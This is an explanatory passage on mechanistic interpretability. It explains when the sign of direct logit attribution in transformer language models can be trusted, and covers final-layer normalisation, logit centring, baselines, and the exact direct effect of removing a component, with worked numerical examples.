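# When the sign of direct logit attribution can be trusted in transformer language models

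## How a component's output reaches the logits

Direct logit attribution is a technique for explaining a language model's predictions. It splits the score that the model gives to a possible next word into contributions from the model's internal parts, each with a size and a sign. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer what neural networks compute, and researchers apply it to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

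If direct logit attribution gives an attention head a score of +0.5 for the word "Mary", removing the head may well lower the model's logit for "Mary" slightly, as most people would expect, but this is not guaranteed. Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides its internal vector by a number that depends on the vector's length. The head helps set that length, but direct logit attribution treats the divisor as a constant.

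### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). For the next position in the text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

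Between the text and the logits, the model keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of d numbers for the token. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network or FFN). The attention part has several heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions to the current one by averaging vectors computed there and multiplying the result by a matrix. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the current vector and contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by that number.

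Each component adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) centred their account of transformers on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the running total, which is the embedding plus every output so far, the residual stream. They also showed that each attention head has a well-defined output. The usual description of attention obscures this because it concatenates the results of all heads and multiplies them by a single output matrix. Splitting that matrix into blocks, one per head, turns the product into a sum in which each head adds its own vector. Each neuron in an MLP layer likewise adds its own vector.

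So after the last layer the residual stream at a position, written h here, is a plain sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each c is the output of one component, which can be the embedding, a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or one of the constant bias vectors that some layers add. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the model, as long as nothing is counted twice. For example, the analysis can include an MLP layer or its individual neurons, but not both.

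The last matrix in the model is the unembedding, which has one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row w with the vector that reaches the unembedding. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results; it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction.) Nearly every transformer normalises h, the sum of the component outputs c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, before this step. Without normalisation, the logit would be w·h = w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ, and removing a component would subtract exactly its own term from the logit.

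### What the final normalisation does

Two kinds of normalisation are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses. For a vector h with d entries it computes

μ = (1/d) Σ hᵢ

s = √( (1/d) Σ (hᵢ − μ)² )

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · (hᵢ − μ) / s + bᵢ

Here g is the gain, a learned multiplier for each dimension, and b is a learned bias. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little to LayerNorm's success and proposed leaving it out:

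s = √( (1/d) Σ hᵢ² )

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / s

When the mean of h is zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same number. Qwen3, Gemma-3, OLMo-3 and other recent open models use RMSNorm. Implementations usually add a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as an example. The constant is too small to matter for a residual stream of ordinary size.

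Most of this is linear, meaning that applying the step to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Subtracting the mean is linear because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so we can centre each component separately without changing the total. Here x denotes the residual stream after centring. RMSNorm does not centre, so in a model that uses it, x is h. In both cases s equals |x| / √d, which is proportional to the length of x.

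The gain is linear too, and it can move to the other side of the dot product. Multiplying the entries of x by g and then taking the dot product with w gives the same number as multiplying the entries of w by g and leaving x alone. Centring can move across in the same way. This yields the token direction:

u = g ⊙ w, minus its own mean if the model uses LayerNorm

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Interpretability researchers call the operation folding the normalisation into the unembedding. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, build the same vector to compare how different models turn internal states into words. The bias b adds w·b to the logit, a constant for each token whatever the input, and the rest of the analysis can leave it out. What remains is

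L = u·x / s

The division by s cannot be folded into the neighbouring weights because it is not linear. Doubling x also doubles s and leaves L unchanged, whereas a linear operation would double L. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with batch normalisation, which estimates its mean and variance during training and then uses the same estimates for every input. In a finished model, batch normalisation is therefore a fixed linear step that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute s from each vector, so every component in x affects the number that divides all of them.

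### The score and why it adds up

Since x is the sum of the components, L splits into one term for each:

L = u·x / s = u·c₁/s + u·c₂/s + … + u·cₙ/s

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component:

D = u·c / s

with s taken from the forward pass, that is, from the run of the model under study. The D values of all components add up to L exactly. No approximation has entered so far, and the formula is a correct piece of bookkeeping about a single run. The assumption of a fixed scale comes in when someone uses D to predict what would happen without the component, because s would then be a different number.

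The scale s is positive and, at a given position, is the same for every component and every token, so it affects the size of the D values but not their signs. D therefore has the same sign as u·c. That sign depends on the angle between the component's output and the token direction, not on the rest of the residual stream.

For example, suppose a model has three dimensions, RMSNorm and three components: an embedding, one head and one MLP layer. Let the token's unembedding row be w = (1, 2, 3) and the gain be g = (0.5, 1, 0.5), so their elementwise product is u = (0.5, 2, 1.5). The three components' outputs sum to x = (5, 1, 1). The squared entries of x have a mean of 27/3 = 9, so the root mean square is s = 3.

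| Component | c | u·c | D = u·c / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1, 0) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Head | (3, 0, 0) | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| MLP layer | (1, 2, 1) | 6 | +2 |
| Sum | (5, 1, 1) | 6 | L = 2 |

The ordinary forward pass divides x by 3, multiplies by the gain, and takes the dot product with w, which also gives 2.

Comparing the sum with the model's own output is a useful way to test code. *reward-lens* (2026), a library that applies the decomposition to reward models (models that output a single score for a text instead of logits), checks that the contributions plus a bias match the model's reward to floating-point precision, and describes this as its cleanest correctness check. Such a test catches a forgotten component or a misplaced gain, but not a misleading sign, because the D values add up to L whether or not removing a component would move L in the direction its D suggests.

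Taking the dot product of a component with the raw row w instead of u ignores the gain and can give D the wrong sign. In the example, a component that wrote (3, −1, 0) would have w·c = +1 but u·c = −0.5. This error is unrelated to the changing scale, and properly folding in the gain removes it.

### Where the method came from

Reading a transformer's inner vectors through its own unembedding goes back to the logit lens of 2020. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the whole residual stream at a middle layer, then looks at which tokens score highest. Repeating this across layers shows how a prediction develops with depth, but it does not show which part of a layer was responsible, because the residual stream is a running total. Direct logit attribution reads each summand of that total separately. It also divides every summand by the final s, whereas the logit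 lens normalises each intermediate state by that state's own scale.

Elhage and colleagues supplied the additive view of transformers that makes direct logit attribution possible. They worked with toy attention-only transformers of at most two layers, and ignored normalisation in the main text. In an appendix, they explain that everything in normalisation except the scaling can be folded into adjacent weights, and that the scaling then acts as "a variable reweighting" of the terms that pass through it. They note that this makes it hard to compare paths that go through different sets of layers.

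*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The paper studied how the model supplies the missing final name in a sentence where Mary and John visit a shop and "John gave a drink to" somebody. The right answer is "Mary", and a few heads in the late layers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check this, the researchers took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding row of a name, and compared it with how strongly the head attended to that name. For the copying heads, the two correlated above 0.81. Almost from the start, the method was also used to study negative contributions, since the paper identified two "Negative Name Mover Heads" that attend to a name and write in the direction opposite to its unembedding row.

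In a footnote to the same paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the final LayerNorm leaves these dot products "not appropriately scaled". They had tried to approximate the normalisation, found the attempts complicated, and got similar correlations and plots. That is decent reassurance for a scatter plot over 500 examples, but weaker reassurance about the sign of any one head on any one prompt. They did not rely on it for their argument, because they had identified both groups of heads by intervening on the model.

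The fixed-scale form is still in common use. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so often produces a word that its instructions forbid, and used the formula for D, with the final normalisation "treated as a fixed linear map". On prompts where the model strongly favoured the forbidden word, the last MLP layer scored +9.7 for that word when the model obeyed and +12.4 when it did not. The last attention layer scored −1.2 and −0.8 respectively. Rana concludes from the signs of these scores that the MLPs push towards the word and attention pushes against it. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, likewise interpreted a larger positive attribution as a component directly raising the logit of the correct answer.

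*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) simplifies further. It starts from a more careful expression that includes the Jacobian of the normalisation, the matrix of derivatives describing how the normalised vector responds to a small change in x. It then replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix, on the grounds that the omitted factor acts much like a rescaling at each step in the models it tests. How closely this approximation holds matters because rescaling by a positive number never changes a sign, so every sign of D would be safe if the normalisation did nothing else.

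Training a model without normalisation avoids the issue altogether, because a component's attribution is then exactly what its own output adds to the logit. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) does this with small transformers on arithmetic tasks, but few people can choose how the models they want to understand are trained.

### Three quantities with similar names

Even without normalisation, a component affects the output by more than one route. In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) omits normalisation for simplicity and writes the logits as W(a + R(a)), where a is a head's output, R(a) is everything the later parts of the model compute from it, and W is the unembedding matrix. Wa is the direct effect and WR(a) is the indirect effect. When Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect on the logits, they included routes through later MLP layers and blocked only those through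 other attention heads, so Wa, WR(a) and this broader direct effect need separate names.

D, the direct logit attribution, is u·c / s with s held at its value from the original forward pass.

The exact direct effect of a component is the change it causes in L. To find it, we remove the component's output from x and recompute s, holding all other outputs fixed. In the three-dimensional example, removing the head raises L from 2 to 3.18, so the head's exact direct effect is about −1.18, even though D is +0.5.

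The total effect is the change in the model's output from altering the component and rerunning every later layer, so it also includes the resulting changes in those layers' outputs.

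## What the sign is measured against

D, the exact direct effect and the total effect are all measured in logits, and the logit scale has no natural zero. Even if the model's final normalisation is a fixed scaling, a component with a positive D for a token can leave that token's probability unchanged or lower it. Whether a score counts as promotion depends on what we compare it with. Researchers choose that comparison in several places, often without stating it.

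### The constant that softmax ignores

Adding a constant a to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax, and their sum, by eᵃ. This factor cancels, so every probability stays the same.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and a component's D is +2 for token A, +3 for B and +4 for C. The component can't raise the probability of all three, even though every score is positive, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Subtracting the mean of 3 from each score gives −1, 0 and +1. These scores describe the same effect on the probabilities, but A's score is now negative.

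*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports an example in Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. Layer 31 of this 32-layer model raised the logits of all tokens without affecting the probabilities.

Ordinary training does not fix the constant either. The cross-entropy loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so it depends only on probabilities. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row lowers all logits at a position by the same number and leaves the loss unchanged. Some developers add a further penalty, the z-loss, which keeps the log of the softmax's denominator near a target. This fixes the constant, but not at a mean logit of zero. *Output Embedding Centering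 for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained at different learning rates and found that the mean logit settled at negative values with z-loss and diverged at the higher learning rates with no such control.

Ignoring bias terms, the mean logit is found by averaging each component's D over the vocabulary and summing these averages. The zero point of a raw D therefore depends partly on training settings unrelated to the token under study. For example, if Rana's scores for the forbidden word are raw, the last MLP layer may have promoted the word, suppressed it or done neither, depending on how much it added to the logits of other words.

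### Centring over the vocabulary

The usual remedy is to subtract the mean of D over all tokens:

centred D = (u − ū)·c / s

where ū is the average of all token directions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used this score on a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with the gain included and s fixed at its value in the forward pass. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also centred their logits, so that a shift shared by all tokens would not look like an effect on the right one.

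TransformerLens, an interpretability library, centres the unembedding by default when it loads a model, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) explains. Someone who uses the model's original weights gets the uncentred matrix. Two people can therefore apply the formula for D correctly to the same model and prompt and report opposite signs.

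*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that centring the log-probabilities gives the same numbers as centring the logits. A centred logit is therefore the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability across the vocabulary, and unlike a raw logit, you can compute it from the full list of probabilities. So a positive centred D supports the claim that the component raises the token relative to the average token. But that average counts every token equally, and nearly all tokens are negligible candidates in any given sentence, so a component can raise a token relative to the average while raising its one serious rival more.

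### The change in log-probability

To find out whether the token itself becomes more likely, we have to weight the average by probability. The log-probability of token t is

log pₜ = Lₜ − log Σᵥ exp(Lᵥ)

Its derivative is 1 − pₜ with respect to the token's own logit and −pᵥ with respect to another token's logit. Scaling the component's output up by a small fraction ε, with s held fixed, raises each logit Lᵥ by εDᵥ. To first order, then,

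change in log pₜ ≈ ε · (Dₜ − Σᵥ pᵥDᵥ)

The bracketed term is the token's D minus the probability-weighted mean of D. A constant added to every D value cancels here too, because the probabilities add up to 1. The next table applies the formula to the three-token example for two model predictions.

| Token | D | Centred D | Bracket when A, B, C have probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Bracket when they have 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
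|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| B | +3 | 0 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| C | +4 | +1 | +1.7 | +0.3 |

The component writes the same vector in both cases, but B gains probability when its main rival is A and loses probability when its main rival is C. The token with the highest D always gains probability, and the token with the lowest D always loses it. For every token in between, the sign of the change depends on what the model was already predicting.

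A formula for small changes may be too crude for a component with large D values. Removing the whole component, still at fixed s, lowers log pₜ by Dₜ + log Σᵥ pᵥ exp(−Dᵥ). This drop is never less than the bracket, because the log of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. A positive first-order sign therefore stays positive under full removal at fixed s, but a negative one can turn positive.

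*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* derives the same expression by differentiating the loss. Its method, LOCOS, looks for attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. The paper splits the bracket into (1 − pₜ)Dₜ, which it calls the dominant term, and a sum of −pᵥDᵥ over the other tokens. It then drops the sum and concludes that a larger raw score for the right answer means a lower loss. But the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − pₜ, so the dropped sum carries as much total weight as the term that is kept. Dropping it is reasonable when a head adds little to the logits of the likely rivals. It gives the wrong sign for token B in the last column of the table, which has a raw D of +3 but loses probability.

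Probability and log-probability always move in the same direction, so either can be used to find the sign. The size of a change is harder to interpret. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, and that log-probability barely rises further once the token is the model's top guess. Probability can also miss negative components in some settings, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). A positive sign alone does not establish that a component writes towards the token, because log-probability can also rise when the component lowers the logits of competing tokens.

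### Differences between two tokens

Many studies avoid the question of which average to use by comparing two tokens. The score is then D for A minus D for B, or (u_A − u_B)·c / s, and any shared constant cancels. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used such differences to compare open models with closed ones. The difference between two logits equals the difference between two log-probabilities, so an outsider can compute it from the few log-probabilities that some commercial interfaces return. It is also exactly linear in the normalised vector, unlike a single log-probability. A positive score supports the claim that the component raises the odds of A against B. Comparing two tokens usually also limits the error from the changing scale, since that error grows with L and L tends to be smaller for a pair.

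In the sentence about Mary and John, taking the difference between the two names' logits cancels any increase that a component gives both names equally because a name is due. In the multiple-choice study, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Olmo's MLP layers raised the logits of all four answer letters but contributed almost nothing to the gap between the predicted letter and its closest competitor. The increases in that gap came from attention in layers 26, 27 and 29. If only the right letter's logit had been measured, the MLPs would have appeared to choose the answer.

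Adding the letters' scores together loses this distinction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked why models that refuse hazardous questions will answer them in multiple-choice form. They looked for the heads that select an answer by summing each head's scores for the letters A, B, C and D. A head that gives A +3 and each other letter −1 strongly favours A but has a sum of zero, while a head that raises every token in the vocabulary has a high sum. The heads they found may still be the right ones, because Wiegreffe and colleagues plotted both sums and differences for the heads of Olmo and saw a large overlap between heads that promote letters in general and heads that favour one letter over another.

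A logit difference doesn't show how each token's logit changed separately. A component that lowers John's logit by 1 and leaves Mary's unchanged gets the same +1 as one that raises Mary's by 1 and leaves John's unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits or log-probabilities too, although they trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. The sign can also depend on the choice of rival token. In the three-token example, B scores +1 against A and −1 against C.

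### The component's usual output

Besides comparing tokens, D compares the component's output with the zero vector, which is only one possible baseline.

Suppose that a head's average output would give a token +1.5 at the current scale, and that its output on this prompt gives +0.5. Relative to zero, the head promotes the token. Relative to its own mean, it suppresses the token by 1. Both statements are true: the model is better disposed to the token with this head than with a silent one, and worse disposed than if the head had behaved as usual. The score relative to the mean is

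u·(c − c̄) / s

where c̄ is the component's average output. Summed over all components, these scores give L minus the logit that an average residual stream would have at the same s, so the bookkeeping still works.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. But a mean depends on which prompts are averaged. When Epifantsev and colleagues tested their heads on multiple-choice questions, one of their replacement values was each head's average over open-ended questions. A head that writes towards the answer letters on every multiple-choice prompt is highly active compared with that average, but would appear to do nothing compared with an average over multiple-choice prompts.

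Using the component's output on one other input as the baseline narrows the comparison further. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing the two picks out components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses components that write "the answer is a country", since they do so on both prompts.

On general text, the choice of baseline may matter less than these examples suggest. Rushing and Nanda replaced heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on unrelated text, and report that for most heads the substitute had a direct effect near zero on the correct token. If so, a clearly positive or negative score will usually keep its sign whether the baseline is zero or a random other input. Narrow tasks are riskier because a head's average can be far from zero when every prompt calls for a name or a letter.

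LOCOS compares a head's contributions from different parts of the same text. It takes the head's total contribution to the answer from the passage containing the relevant fact, called the needle, and subtracts what the head contributes on average from an equal length of other text. In an illustrative example in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, the 12 tokens of the needle contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about +4.5. A score can be negative because the head's contribution from the needle is negative, or because the head contributes positively to the answer but mainly from other text. The paper gives the second explanation for its most negative heads, and removing them hurt retrieval no more than removing random heads. A negative LOCOS score is therefore poor evidence that a head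 suppresses the answer.

### Leaving out the gain or the scale

The code that computes the score can also change its sign. The LOCOS formula, as printed, multiplies a head's output by the raw unembedding row w, omitting both the gain and the division by s. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* justifies this on the grounds that the final rescaling is "approximately constant across heads at a given step" and so does not affect their ranking. This is correct for s, which is a single number, but not for the gain, which has a separate value for each dimension and so affects heads differently depending on which dimensions they write in.

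In the three-dimensional model above, w = (1, 2, 3) and g = (0.5, 1, 0.5). Without the gain, a head that writes (3, 0, 0) scores 3 and a head that writes (0, 1, 0) scores 2. With the gain they score 1.5 and 2, so their order reverses. Signs can also reverse, as with the component (3, −1, 0). If all entries of the gain were equal and positive, omitting it would not change any signs or the order of the scores. The size of the error depends on how unequal the entries are in a given model, but folding the gain into w takes so little computation that there is no good reason to omit it.

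Leaving out s doesn't change the sign on a single prompt, because s is positive. In an average over prompts, however, leaving it out gives more weight to prompts whose residual stream has a large norm. LOCOS averages over all the steps at which the model produces a correct answer token, without correcting for this weighting.

Epifantsev and colleagues apply the final normalisation to the head's output on its own. Both of their models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, use RMSNorm, so a letter's score is u·c divided by the root mean square of c instead of that of x. This divisor is also positive, so the sign on any one prompt is the sign of D. (With LayerNorm, the same procedure would add the bias term w·b to every component's score, and that constant could decide the sign for a weakly aligned component.) Normalising the head's output on its own removes its strength, so a weak write counts as much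 in the average as a strong one in the same direction.

Two prompts are enough to show how both practices can go wrong:

| | s | Root mean square of c | u·c | D = u·c / s | c normalised alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | +8 | +2 | +4 |
| Prompt 2 | 10 | 1 | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| Mean | | | −1 | +0.5 | −3 |

The mean of D is positive. The mean of u·c is negative because prompt 2 has the larger s and so gets more weight. Normalising the head's output alone also gives a negative mean, because on prompt 2 that output is small but points more directly away from the token.

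Both papers also removed the top-ranked heads and measured the effect. Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions that it usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. Disabling the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to about 0.65, while disabling random heads from the same layers made little difference. The formulas can evidently identify influential heads at the top of a ranking. They are much less reliable for the sign of a head with a modest score, because a change of weights could make the average positive or negative.

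### Averages over prompts

Even with the right formula, an average can hide what a head does. A head with a D of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages zero, the same as a head that never affects the token. When Wiegreffe and colleagues separated their results by the letter the model predicted, some of Olmo's heads had letter-specific roles. A head that always favours A over the other letters promotes the right answer when that answer is A and works against it otherwise. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, its effects largely cancel in a study that pools all the questions.

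Rushing and Nanda observed that a head's direct effect is substantial on only a small share of tokens, so for some measurements they kept only the 2% of tokens where it was highest. This makes a rare effect visible, but the selection favours positive values, so the result is weak evidence of the head's usual sign. They also warn that an average over all text "hides a lot of important detail", though they were writing about self-repair, where other parts of the model tend to offset the loss of a component.

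Filtering by correctness introduces a similar bias. LOCOS scores heads only on questions the model got right, as do Epifantsev and colleagues. If a head suppresses the right answer strongly enough to cause a mistake, that question drops out of the average, so the head looks less harmful than it is.

A simple safeguard is to report how often the score is positive along with its mean. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* does this in an example with made-up but typical numbers, where a head with a mean score of 3.8 is positive in 188 of 200 trials. Omitting s cannot change the sign on a single step, so the weighting problem that affects the mean has little effect on this share. A share near one half could come from a head that does almost nothing or from one that has large effects in both directions, and telling them apart requires the spread of D across prompts.

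## Removing a component and normalising again

The comparisons so far all kept s at its value from the forward pass. Removing a component also changes s, and the size of that change determines whether D has the right sign.

### The exact direct effect

Removing c from x leaves x − c, and the final normalisation then divides by s' = |x − c| / √d. Since u·x = sL and u·c = sD, the logit after removal is

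L' = (u·x − u·c) / s' = (L − D)(s/s')

The exact direct effect is the logit with the component minus the logit without it:

L − L' = L − (L − D)(s/s') = (s/s')[D − (1 − s'/s)L]

A positive value means the component raised the logit. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define the direct effect in the same way and describe direct logit attribution as an approximation to it. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, replacing s with a constant. In those models, direct logit attribution equals the direct effect.

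Inside the square brackets, D is the component's own contribution at the original scale, and (1 − s'/s)L comes from rescaling. If s'/s is 0.95, removing the component shortens the residual stream by 5%. The model then divides what is left by a smaller number, so every other contribution grows by a factor of 1/0.95. The formula subtracts the rescaling term from the component's score because the component kept those other contributions smaller while it was present. The factor s/s' outside the brackets is positive, so it changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

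### When the sign reverses

The exact direct effect and D have opposite signs if and only if D lies between 0 and the threshold (1 − s'/s)L.

Suppose a token has a logit of 12, a head has a D of +0.5 for it, and removing the head multiplies the scale by 0.95. The threshold is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, and D is below it. Without the head the logit is 11.5 / 0.95 ≈ 12.11, so the exact direct effect is about −0.11. Direct logit attribution would list this head as promoting the token, even though removing the head raises the logit.

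When L is positive and removal shortens the stream, a component with a positive D raises the logit only if its share of the logit is larger than the fraction of the stream's length lost by removing it. The head supplies 0.5/12, or about 4.2%, of the logit, but removing it shortens the stream by 5%, so D has the wrong sign. D also has the wrong sign in the three-dimensional model from earlier, where the head supplies a quarter of the logit and removing it shortens the stream by 53%.

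A negative D can also be misleading. If removal lengthens the stream, the model divides the remaining contributions by a larger number, and a positive logit shrinks towards zero. That loss can outweigh the gain from removing a negative contribution. Negative logits reverse the roles of the two cases:

| L | s'/s | Threshold | D | Logit after removal | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
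| +12 | 0.95 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +12.11 | −0.11 |
| +12 | 1.05 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +11.90 | +0.10 |
| −12 | 0.95 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −12.11 | +0.11 |
| −12 | 1.05 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −11.90 | −0.10 |

The sign of D can sometimes be trusted without knowing s' precisely. For a token with a positive logit L, a negative D has the correct sign whenever removing the component shortens the stream, and the true suppression is then larger than the magnitude of D. With L = 12 and s'/s = 0.95, for example, a D of −0.5 corresponds to an exact direct effect of −1.16. A positive D at least as large as L also has the correct sign, because the threshold is always below L.

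### What removal does to the length

Whether removal shortens the stream depends on the angle between the component and x, as well as on the component's size:

|x − c|² = |x|² − 2x·c + |c|²

Removing the component shortens the stream when 2x·c is greater than |c|², and lengthens it when 2x·c is smaller. Li and Xu (2026), in *FN-Prune*, derive the same boundary for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. To find which experts they could delete with the least harm, they compared the output of the next RMSNorm with and without each expert's contribution. They prove that, before the gain, the difference is a scaled copy of the contribution plus a correction parallel to the residual stream, and that these two parts can reinforce or cancel each other. At the final normalisation, taking the dot product of their formula with the token's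 unembedding row gives the exact direct effect above.

Removing a component usually shortens the stream. Even a component at right angles to the sum of all the others adds length, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Removal lengthens the stream only when the component c points against that sum strongly enough that their dot product is below −|c|²/2.

How large a component must be to bring s'/s down to 0.95 depends heavily on its alignment with the stream. An output parallel to x needs only 5% of the stream's length, whereas an output at right angles to everything else needs about 31%. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components are often correlated, so a head's output tends to line up with the stream. They expect this especially when the head strongly predicts the right token, because other components are then probably predicting it too. The 5% reduction in the example is realistic, since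 they found one of about that size when they removed a single last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

### Two tokens

The logit of 12 in the example depends on where zero is set, and the logit scale has no natural zero. A shift shared by all tokens changes L, D and the threshold, so it can change whether the sign reverses. Centred scores and differences between two tokens avoid this.

Both tokens share the same s and s', so subtracting one formula from the other gives

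(s/s')[(D_A − D_B) − (1 − s'/s)(L_A − L_B)]

The correction is now proportional to A's lead over B. For a component that scores +0.2 for A against B, with s'/s = 0.95, the result depends on how confident the model already is:

| A's lead in logits | Odds of A against B | Threshold | Exact direct effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | +0.21 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.05 | +0.16 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
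| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.32 |

For tied tokens the correction is zero and the exact direct effect is D multiplied by s/s', so its sign is always right. The correction grows with the lead and eventually exceeds any fixed D. Rushing and Nanda give a milder example in which s/s' is only 1.02. With a gap of 10 logits between two tokens, rescaling alone shifts the gap by 0.2. In the models they study, they regard a head's direct effect as significant if it is about 1 or more.

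Multiplying all logits by the same factor has the same effect as changing the softmax temperature, which users lower to make a model's choices more predictable. Removing a component that lengthens the stream is therefore like subtracting the component's own contribution and lowering the temperature. The lower temperature always favours the token that is already ahead. If B leads A, the sign of a positive score for A can be trusted, but the sign of a small negative score may be wrong.

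Reversals are largest when the lead is large, but the probabilities can then barely change. If A and B were the only tokens in the vocabulary, removing the component in the last row of the table would raise A's probability from 0.99995 to 0.99997. The reversal in the logit difference is real, but it has almost no effect on which token the model produces. A study that averages logit differences over confident predictions can still get the wrong sign.

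### Replacing a component instead

Researchers often use a baseline other than zero, such as the component's average output. Rushing and Nanda derived a formula that also covers these baselines. They considered a head in the last layer of a model with parallel attention, where a layer's attention and MLP read the same input. Only the final normalisation responds to such a head, so its exact direct effect is also its total effect.

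Let D' = u·c'/s be the score of the replacement output c' at the original scale, and let s' now be the scale after the replacement. The effect of the original output relative to its replacement is

(s/s')[D − D' − (1 − s'/s)L]

Setting D' to zero gives back the formula for removal. (Rushing and Nanda subtract the original logit from the new one, so their version has the opposite sign.) The relevant sign is now that of D − D', which has to exceed the same threshold. A replacement often restores some of the missing length, which lowers the threshold. In the example with L = 12, if the replacement raises s'/s to 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.12. If D' is +0.1, the exact effect is then about +0.28, and the head counts as a promoter again.

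A replacement can also lengthen the stream. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models that judged statements true or false. They pushed a few important neurons towards, and then well past, the values those neurons take on statements of the opposite kind. On true statements in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the stream grew longer as they pushed harder. At the strongest push, a fixed output elsewhere in the stream reached the logits at 0.926 of its normal strength in Gemma and 0.890 in Qwen. The stream lengthens because the squared term in the length formula outgrows the linear term once the injected output is large enough. Someone who swaps in a strong opposing output is therefore more likely to misjudge a component with a small negative D.

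Ahmad and colleagues also argue that rescaling by a positive number cannot change a sign. This is true in their case, where they asked whether the scores of other components changed sign after the intervention. Each of those scores is u·c divided by a positive scale, so replacing that scale with another positive one does not change the sign. But the effect of removing a component is the difference between two logits with different divisors, so the argument does not apply to its sign.

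Chlenski and colleagues split the change in another way. For removal, their decomposition is

L − L' = D − (1 − s'/s)L'

with the logit after removal, L', in the correction. They call D the direct term and the remainder the indirect term. In the example these are +0.5 and about −0.61. Multiplying out the brackets in the formula used above gives +0.53 and −0.63 instead, with the same total of −0.11. A statement about how much of an effect comes from normalisation is therefore incomplete without the split that produced it, although the total and its sign do not depend on that choice.

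Chlenski and colleagues point out that the indirect term can be nonzero even when the change is perpendicular to the logit's unembedding direction. D is then zero, but removing the component still changes the logit. Their "indirect" term is different from the indirect effect that passes through later layers, because both of their terms arise at the final normalisation.

### Accounting or intervention

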